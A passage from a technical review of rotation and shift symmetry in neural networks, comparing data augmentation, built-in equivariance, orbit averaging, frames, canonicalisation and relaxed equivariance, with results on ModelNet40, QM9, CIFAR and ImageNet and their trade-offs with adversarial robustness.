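On ModelNet40, building rotation invariance into the architecture and learning it through augmentation each lowered accuracy on objects in their original orientation by 16 to 18 points. But the network trained without augmentation was nearly useless on rotated objects, so whether invariance does harm depends on which orientations occur in use. The researchers did not try to maximize accuracy, so stronger networks might lose less.

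### Deciding whether to augment

Augmentation can be harmless or even helpful when the data is asymmetric. The molecules in the QM9 dataset are even more aligned than the objects in ModelNet40, scoring 98.3% on the same test, yet augmentation usually improved predictions of their properties or made little difference. The alignment came from the software that generated the molecules' shapes and had little to do with those properties.

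Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a second test, which measures how well orientation alone predicts the label. They used an untrained equivariant network to assign each object an orientation, and trained a model to predict the label from that orientation. They then repeated this with randomly rotated objects. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones, a ratio of 1.41. For the three QM9 properties they reported, the ratio of errors was between 1.02 and 1.05.

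Together, the two tests suggest avoiding augmentation when the data is aligned, orientation predicts the label, and the model will be used only on objects in their usual positions. Lawrence and colleagues have not established how high the second ratio must be before augmentation does harm.

Equivariant layers may also help on aligned data because small parts of an object are less aligned than the whole. When the researchers repeated the first test on small groups of neighbouring points from ModelNet40, accuracy was 55.6% for 10 points and 81.5% for 100, compared with 96.6% for all 1,024. An edge or corner can face almost any direction, even on an upright chair. A network could therefore benefit from equivariant early layers and still use the orientation of the whole object later, as the hybrid octic transformers can.

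Asymmetric data also undermines the earlier guarantee that orbit averaging improves any predictor. Take a linear model with two features of equal variance, one invariant and one that reverses its sign under a flip. Let their correlation be $\rho$, and let the target depend only on the invariant feature. With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas of Lawrence and colleagues give

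$$\text{ordinary fit: }\frac{2\sigma^2}{n-3},\qquad \text{fit, then averaged: }\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-3)(1-\rho^2)}.$$

If $\rho=0.95$, averaging makes the error about five times larger. The two features are then almost identical, so the fit can put too much weight on one and too little on the other with little effect on its predictions. Averaging removes the second feature but leaves the wrong weight on the first.

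Training with full augmentation avoids this problem because it estimates the weight of the invariant feature directly. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, in this linear setting, full augmentation always helps when there are comfortably more examples than weights. When there are more weights than examples, it can do harm if a few invariant features are strongly correlated with non-invariant ones, because the model can no longer use the non-invariant features as substitutes.

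### Capacity spent on rare poses

Augmentation also makes a network learn to recognise objects in poses that may rarely occur. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), trained a convolutional network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Adding random rotations of up to 180° either way during training raised its accuracy on randomly rotated photographs from 34.0% to 83.8%, but lowered accuracy on upright ones from 92.9% to 85.0%.

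On ModelNet40, augmentation and built-in equivariance lowered accuracy by similar amounts, which suggests that the loss came from the missing orientation information. On ImageNet-100, only the augmented network lost accuracy on upright photographs, so the loss there more likely came from having to learn so many poses.

Augmentation can reduce accuracy on particular classes in the same way as a built-in constraint. Adding 6s rotated by 180 degrees to the training set gives the network images labelled "6" that look just like images labelled "9". Some researchers have therefore chosen augmentations separately for each class or image.

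### Rotations and adversarial changes

An adversarial attack tries to make a network give a wrong answer by changing each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Kamath and colleagues found a trade-off between resisting such attacks and handling rotations and shifts.

Training ordinary and group-convolutional networks with larger random rotations, shifts or both made their predictions more stable under these transformations but less stable under adversarial attack. Ordinary networks were also trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. The larger the attacks in training, the less invariant these networks became to rotations and shifts.

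The table gives accuracies for the CIFAR-10 network. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Training | Upright | Randomly rotated | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.1% |
| Rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Rotations, then both in gradually harder stages | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

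Kamath and colleagues' staged method reduces the trade-off but does not remove it. Without adversarial training, the network has almost no resistance to this attack with or without rotations, so the harm from augmentation appears only under weaker attacks.

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simplified setting. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label (+1 or −1) with probability $p$ and does not change under rotation. It also has $d$ weak features, which rotation moves around. Together the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but an attacker can reverse the average value of each by changing it by only $4/\sqrt d$. A classifier that resists the attack must rely on the strong feature, which is sometimes wrong. If its accuracy on rotated inputs is $s$, its accuracy under attack is at most

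$$1-\frac{s(1-p)}{p}.$$

For $s=0.9$, this limit is 61% if $p=0.7$ but 95% if $p=0.95$, so the trade-off is severe only when the strong feature is unreliable. The proof adapts an earlier proof about ordinary accuracy and adversarial robustness, so it does not show that invariance itself makes a network fragile.

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, give a more direct argument. A linear classifier that is invariant to wrap-around shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. Suppose the task is to tell a white dot (1) from a black dot (−1) on a grey background (0) in an image of 1,024 pixels. If the dot is always in the same place, an ordinary linear classifier can use that pixel alone, and an attacker has to change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary. The invariant classifier adds up all the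 pixels, so changing each by 1/1,024 is enough. Singla and colleagues also found that shift invariance reduced robustness in realistic networks on real datasets.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports that alternating between the two kinds of training helps balance them, but that even the best method usually falls short of models trained for one kind alone.

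Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that equivariant layers could improve resistance to attacks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their most robust mixed design replaced the first layer with parallel ordinary, rotation-equivariant and scale-equivariant branches. A ten-layer network made entirely of equivariant convolutions was 65.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a multi-step attack that changed pixels by up to 1% of the brightness range.

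The improvement did not carry over reliably to images that were also blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. Under an attack of the same size, the ordinary network averaged 7.3% accuracy on these images, and a design with only the ordinary and rotation branches averaged 13.6%. Adding the scale branch lowered accuracy to 3.0%, even though the three-branch design had been the most robust on clean images.

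These findings do not directly contradict those of Kamath and colleagues, because Kamath and colleagues varied the range of transformations in training, while Wang, Uddin and colleagues varied the architecture. Training on large rotations seems to make networks more vulnerable to pixel attacks, while the effect of built-in equivariance seems to depend on the symmetry and the design. Rotation-equivariant networks have a clearer advantage against attacks that rotate or otherwise transform the image, as Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo found on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018).

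### Correct symmetries and limited capacity

Imposing a symmetry can do harm even when both the task and the data have it. Chlon and Chlon (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity*, give the example of comparing two directions in space. The cosine of the angle between them is $x_1y_1+x_2y_2+x_3y_3$, which is invariant to rotation and needs three products. A model limited to two products does best by dropping one term, which ignores an axis and so breaks the symmetry. A rotation-invariant model with the same limit can only output a constant.

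An attention head has a similar limit, because it compares two tokens through a fixed number of coordinates, its head dimension. For directions in space, the useful coordinates come in blocks of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and rotation mixes the coordinates within each block. A symmetric head must therefore use a whole block or none of it. Suppose each coordinate reduces the squared error by 1 in the first block, 0.64 in the second and 0.36 in the third. An unconstrained head with six coordinates can reduce the error by $1+3(0.64)+2(0.36)=3.64$. A symmetric head of the same size does best with the first two blocks, which reduce the error by 2.92 and leave two coordinates unused.

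Chlon and Chlon trained heads to reproduce a rotation-invariant similarity between directions. The heads were symmetric only at dimensions where whole blocks fit, such as 4 and 9. At other dimensions an asymmetric head does the task better, so training on more rotated examples would not make the heads symmetric. The experiments did not use images, and in a deep network other layers might compensate for a narrow head.

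Ông and Bökman's proof that an equivariant attention layer cannot cover every equivariant setting of an ordinary one rests partly on the same restriction. Suppose each token has four features: one that quarter-turns leave alone, one whose sign they reverse, and an arrow with two coordinates. A symmetric head of dimension two can hold either the two single features or the arrow. It makes this choice twice, once for computing attention scores and once for the information it passes on. With $H$ heads and $c$ choices each time, covering all the possibilities takes at least

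$$\frac{c^{2H}}{H!}$$

different equivariant designs. For two heads and two choices, that is eight. For a layer with eight heads and 768 features that respects all eight symmetries of the square, it is about $10^{96}$.

Ông and Bökman tested how much the choice of design matters by building six equivariant designs of a small two-head layer. They gave each one random weights and trained the other designs, along with an ordinary attention layer, to imitate it. The ordinary layer learned to imitate all six. With two exceptions, an equivariant layer learned to imitate only a layer of its own design.

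They also trained a vision transformer whose last attention layer was unconstrained. Four of the layer's six heads became rotated or reflected copies of one another, and the other two became individually symmetric, so training can produce a mixture of arrangements. The theorem covers only a single layer with exact symmetry.

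## Can the two routes be combined?

Designers can combine the two routes by adding a wrapper that enforces a symmetry around an ordinary pretrained network, by imposing the symmetry only partly, or by letting the data determine how much of it to impose. A wrapper can make the whole model exactly equivariant, but the model's accuracy still depends on what the network learned in training.

### Averaging over every pose

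The simplest method is orbit averaging at test time, which makes any network exactly equivariant by averaging over every transformed copy of an image. It takes $|G|$ forward passes, or four for quarter-turns and eight for quarter-turns with flips. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) describes a form of averaging for two groups that needs less memory, because memory use grows roughly with the sum of their sizes (4 + 2 = 6) instead of the product.

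The weak point is that the average includes poses the network handles badly. Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, found that plain averaging works well if the network is then fine-tuned, but poorly if it is used as it stands. They therefore train a small network to give each copy a weight $\lambda$:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{\sum_{g}\lambda(gx)\,g^{-1}f(gx)}{\sum_{g}\lambda(gx)}.$$

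Suppose the correct class scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 on the four copies. The plain average is 0.4, but weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 raise it to 0.7. The symmetry remains exact because turning the image only reorders the copies, and each copy keeps its weight. In a test with CLIP and quarter-turns, the extra network increased the running time from 14.2 to 23.5 seconds.

Basu and colleagues also tried putting all the weight on one copy. With CLIP they could choose the copy that best matched a caption, and this worked well. For ordinary classifiers they had no good way to choose, and the results were worse than with plain averaging.

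### Averaging over a few poses

A program cannot average over all rotations in space, because there are infinitely many. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, average over a small set of poses instead, called a frame. The program calculates the frame $F(x)$ from the input, and the frame must turn with it, so that $F(hx)=hF(x)$. For an invariant output, the average is

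$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|F(x)|}\sum_{g\in F(x)}f(g^{-1}x).$$

If $h$ turns the input, each $g$ in the frame becomes $hg$. The network then receives $(hg)^{-1}hx=g^{-1}x$, as before, so the average does not change.

For a point cloud, the program moves the centre to the origin and finds the three perpendicular axes of greatest, intermediate and least spread. It then turns the cloud to align them with the coordinate axes. Each axis can point either way, which gives eight poses, or four if mirror images are excluded, and the network runs once on each pose.

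The frame is undefined when two of the spreads are equal, and it can jump when they are nearly equal. For example, if the three corners of an equilateral triangle move so that it becomes slightly taller, the long axis runs from the base to the tip, but if it becomes slightly flatter, the long axis runs along the base. A tiny change in shape can therefore turn the network's input by 90°.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that, for commonly used groups, no efficiently computable frame that weights all its poses equally keeps the averaged function continuous. Frames with unequal weights can keep it continuous, because a pose's weight can fade to zero before the pose disappears.

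### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation uses only one pose. A function $c(x)$ estimates how far the input has been turned, and the program undoes the turn, runs the network and turns the output back:

$$\bar f(x)=c(x)\,f\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big).$$

This is equivariant for any network $f$, as long as $c(gx)=g\,c(x)$. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) use a small group-convolutional network for $c$. The network scores each possible rotation, and the program picks the one with the highest score. For the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large segmentation network, this added 0.3% to the parameters and 7.3% to the running time.

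The pretrained network may handle the standard pose badly. When Mondal and colleagues trained $c$ only on the classification loss, it rotated upright test photographs to angles all around the circle. They therefore added the loss $-\log p(e\mid x)$, where $p(e\mid x)$ is the probability that $c$ assigns to leaving a training photograph $x$ unchanged. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a pretrained ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned in five ways.

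| Fine-tuning | Upright | Average over eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| Small rotations | 85.8% | 44.9% |
| Rotations by any angle | 80.2% | 74.1% |
| The eight turns only | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Canonicalisation | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Canonicalisation with the added loss | 83.4% | 82.1% |

Augmentation with the same eight rotations came within 2.4 points of the best canonicalised network on rotated photographs and nearly matched it on upright ones. On STL10, another set of photographs, augmentation was 1.3 points better on upright images and equally good on rotated ones.

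Exact equivariance does not ensure good accuracy. Mondal and colleagues added canonicalisation to Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network, without retraining it. Without canonicalisation, Mask R-CNN scored 45.6 on upright photographs and averaged 27.7 over the four quarter-turns. With canonicalisation, it scored 44.5 on both when $c$ had 1.9 million weights, but only 35.8 on both when $c$ had 0.2 million. The smaller $c$ was just as equivariant but worse at finding the upright position.

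*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained function $c$ with a search. The program transforms the image in many ways and keeps the version that CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion rate as most typical. An image and its rotated copy produce the same set of candidates, so the program picks the same version for both, apart from pixel errors and ties. This is much slower than using a small orientation network, because the program has to create and score every candidate.

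The next table shows ImageNet accuracy on upright photographs and, after the slash, on photographs rotated by a random multiple of 45°. The orientation network is the one by Mondal and colleagues, trained on other datasets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 / 49.0% | 79.4 / 58.8% | 77.1 / 67.0% |
| Orientation network | 63.1 / 59.2% | 63.7 / 60.5% | 72.1 / 69.6% |
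| Search | 64.4 / 62.4% | 72.7 / 71.2% | 75.2 / 73.9% |
| Correct angle known | 73.3 / 70.8% | 79.4 / 77.4% | 77.1 / 75.3% |

The search helps on turned photographs but sometimes turns upright ones the wrong way. With these figures, it improves ResNet-50's overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the photographs are randomly turned. For CLIP, the threshold is about 22%. A quick test for whether an image is already upright could prevent some of these errors, and a preliminary version was 95% accurate.

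Singhal and colleagues also applied the search to changes of viewpoint, using a generative model to produce new views of an object. Accuracy on the least favourable views rose from 12% to 62%. This use of the search comes with no guarantee, because the generative model can only estimate what the hidden surfaces look like.

### Is one pose better than an average?

Like a frame, canonicalisation can jump when two poses have almost equal scores. Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026), in *When and How to Canonize*, show how jumps can also make learning harder. Suppose the symmetry is a change of sign, so that $t$ and $-t$ have the same label. One valid rule replaces every number with its absolute value, which keeps nearby numbers close. Another makes a number positive if its absolute value is above ½ and negative otherwise. This leaves 0.51 unchanged but sends 0.49 to −0.49, so a training example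 at one no longer helps with the other.

Sverdlov and colleagues prove that their upper bound on the generalisation gap is at least as low for averaged models as for canonicalised ones, and at least as low for canonicalised models as for unconstrained ones. Actual errors could come in a different order, but averaging performed best in their experiments. On randomly rotated digits, an ordinary network reached 94.7% accuracy, canonicalisation over quarter-turns 96.5%, and averaging over them 97.3%.

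The choice of standard form can matter more than this difference. Sverdlov and colleagues gave a simple network the points of ModelNet40 objects in different orders. It reached 44.1% accuracy with no fixed order, 69.2% with the points sorted by their first coordinate, and 74.2% with them sorted along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps points close in the order close in space. DeepSets, which ignores order by design, reached 75.5%.

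Singhal and colleagues found the opposite ranking for pretrained CLIP on CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by multiples of 45°. Accuracy was 65.4% without correction, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with their search. This is probably because CLIP trained mostly on upright photographs, so most of the copies being averaged were unlike its training data. The digit networks, by contrast, had trained on digits at every angle.

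Canonicalisation can also take less computation than equivariant layers. The molecular networks of Gerhartz and colleagues, which give each atom its own frame, ran four to five times as fast as an established equivariant network, but their errors were larger on all four properties compared.

### Imposing only part of a symmetry

If the data has a symmetry only approximately, a designer may prefer relaxed equivariance. One design adds an unconstrained layer to each equivariant one:

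$$f(x)=f_{\text{eq}}(x)+\lambda f_{\text{free}}(x).$$

The layer is exactly equivariant when $\lambda=0$, and larger values let it depart further. The extra layers roughly double the size of the network.

Another option is to keep an ordinary network and add a penalty to the training loss, such as

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x,g}\,\big\|f(gx)-g f(x)\big\|^2.$$

This penalises equivariance error directly, but only on the training images. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* that neither approach limits the equivariance error of the finished model. Their method instead removes the parts of a layer's weights that are most sensitive to the transformation.

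For example, the weights may be arranged around a circle. Any pattern of weights is then a sum of waves, and a small rotation changes the response of a wave with $k$ cycles at a rate proportional to $k$. The designer chooses a cut-off $b$ and keeps only the waves with $k<b$. With $b=1$, only the constant wave remains and the layer is invariant. Raising $b$ loosens the constraint, and a layer that keeps every wave is unconstrained. For other groups, a matrix decomposition gives the directions that replace the waves.

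Rahman and colleagues bound the change in a linear layer's output relative to the size of the weights and the input. For rotation in the plane, the bound is $\pi b$ plus a remainder. Rotation preserves lengths, so the relative change cannot exceed 2, and the bound is informative only if $b$ is below about 0.64. On the circle, only the constant wave meets that condition. The design limits the change more tightly for small rotations, since turning a one-cycle wave by 30° changes its response by at most 0.52.

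Rahman and colleagues applied the method to pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The vision transformer's accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.3% on the original photographs, and from 77.3% to 80.6% on photographs rotated by up to 30° either way. DINOv2 improved by 1.0 points on the original photographs and 1.6 points on the rotated ones, while ResNet-50 hardly changed. Canonicalisation lowered accuracy on the original photographs by 1.1 to 5.8 points. The main comparison has no separate baseline with rotation augmentation, so it does not show whether the projection works better than augmentation.

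### Relaxing the symmetry only during training

A strict constraint can trap training at a poor solution, as in the two-pixel example. Some methods therefore add unconstrained layers during training and gradually reduce $\lambda$ to zero. The final network is exactly equivariant, but training takes much more computation.

*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* introduces a version that needs less computation. It gives an equivariant network $f$ a second input, a fixed positional signal $p$ that does not rotate with the object. The relaxed model is $h_\lambda(x)=f(x,\lambda p)$, and $\lambda$ again falls to zero.

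The equivariance error during training has a simple bound. Since $f$ is equivariant when both inputs turn together, $g\,h_\lambda(x)=f(gx,\lambda gp)$, whereas $h_\lambda(gx)=f(gx,\lambda p)$. The two differ only in the second input, by at most $2\lambda\|p\|$ if the group preserves lengths. If each of $L$ layers magnifies differences by at most a factor $M$, then

$$\|h_\lambda(gx)-g\,h_\lambda(x)\|\le 2\lambda M^L\|p\|.$$

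The table shows results for a rotation-equivariant version of PointNet on randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects.

| Training | Accuracy | Weights | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equivariant | 67.5% | 2.0 million | 27.6 s |
| Temporary free layers | 74.0% | 9.0 million | 97.6 s |
| Temporary positional signal | 79.6% | 2.0 million | 27.9 s |

The gain depends on the network. For another equivariant network, VN-DGCNN, all the methods scored within half a point of one another. On ImageNet, a small alias-free transformer improved from 70.6% to 71.1%, and shifting the images did not change its accuracy. Keeping the positional signal at test time gave 71.4% on unshifted images but only 70.3% on shifted ones.

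Leaving the symmetry broken was much riskier with Rapidash, the point-cloud network described earlier. The version that also receives a global frame was 88.0% accurate on aligned objects but only 14.8% on randomly rotated ones. With a temporary positional signal, Rapidash reached 84.6% on both, about one percentage point more than the strictly equivariant version.

### Learning how much symmetry to use

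Augmentation with a wider range of rotations helps on rotated photographs but can lower accuracy on upright ones, so some methods learn the range from the data. As Singhal and colleagues describe, Augerino learns one range for each kind of transformation, and InstaAug learns one for each image. A simple method of this kind averages the network's output over random rotations of up to $\theta$ in either direction and trains $\theta$ along with the weights.

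A flexible network can fit its training images without being invariant, so widening the range from $\theta=0$ does not lower the training loss $L(\theta)$. If rotated images are harder to fit, widening the range raises the loss. The remedy is to reward wider ranges by minimising $L(\theta)-\mu\theta$ instead.

Suppose the training loss is the same for every rotation range $\theta$ from 0° to 60°, then rises by $(\theta-60)^2/1000$ beyond 60° because a 6 starts to look like a 9. With $\mu=0.01$ the best range is 65°, but with $\mu=0.1$ it is 110°. The designer's choice of $\mu$ therefore determines how far the range extends past the point where the data makes the loss rise.

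A Bayesian comparison can favour invariance without this reward. It measures how probable the observed labels are under each model, averaged over all settings of its weights. Take ten images and their mirror images, where each pair shares one of two labels. A model that treats all 20 labels as independent coin tosses gives these labels a probability of $1/2^{20}$. An invariant model always gives both images in a pair the same label, so only ten labels can vary independently and the probability is $1/2^{10}$, about a thousand times higher. If the training set contains only one image from each pair, both models give $1/2^{10}$ and the data favour neither.

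A model cannot be exactly invariant to only a limited range of rotations for every image. If it were invariant to all rotations of up to 60°, two such rotations in a row would make it invariant to 120°, and so on round the circle. Averaging the model's outputs over a limited range at test time still limits how much the result changes when the image is rotated. For an image and a copy turned by 10°, averages over 60° either way share 110 of their 120 degrees. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most 1/12, whatever the network has learned.

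### Features that keep track of pose

In self-supervised training, a network learns features from unlabelled images. A common method trains it to produce similar features for two altered copies of an image, so it learns to ignore the alterations. This is a disadvantage if a later task depends on pose, such as a robot grasping a mug by its handle.

Equivariant self-supervised training asks the features to change predictably instead. In the version that Jegelka and Tahmasebi describe, a small network $T$ receives the features of an image and the transformation $a$, and predicts the features of the transformed image. The loss is

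$$\big\|f(ax)-T(a,f(x))\big\|.$$

This loss alone does not force the features to retain pose. An invariant encoder also reduces it to zero, because $T$ can return the features unchanged. Training therefore needs another term, such as the error of a network that predicts $a$ from the two sets of features. The network could not do this if the two sets were identical.

The predicted changes may also be inconsistent with each other. Applying $T$ twice for a quarter-turn need not give the same result as applying it once for a half-turn. Jegelka and Tahmasebi describe a loss that avoids this by comparing two images $x$ and $x'$ before and after the same transformation:

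$$\mathbb{E}_{a,x,x'}\Big[f(ax')^\top f(ax)-f(x')^\top f(x)\Big]^2.$$

If this is zero for all images, the transformation preserves every inner product between features. It must then act on the features as a rotation or reflection, and successive transformations combine correctly.

The possible gain on a pose task is large. If an image is rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability, a model that receives only invariant features can do no better than guessing, which is 25% accurate. If each quarter-turn of the image also turns an arrow in the features by 90°, comparing the arrow before and after the rotation always identifies the angle. But the network has to learn this behaviour, and a low training loss does not guarantee it on new images.
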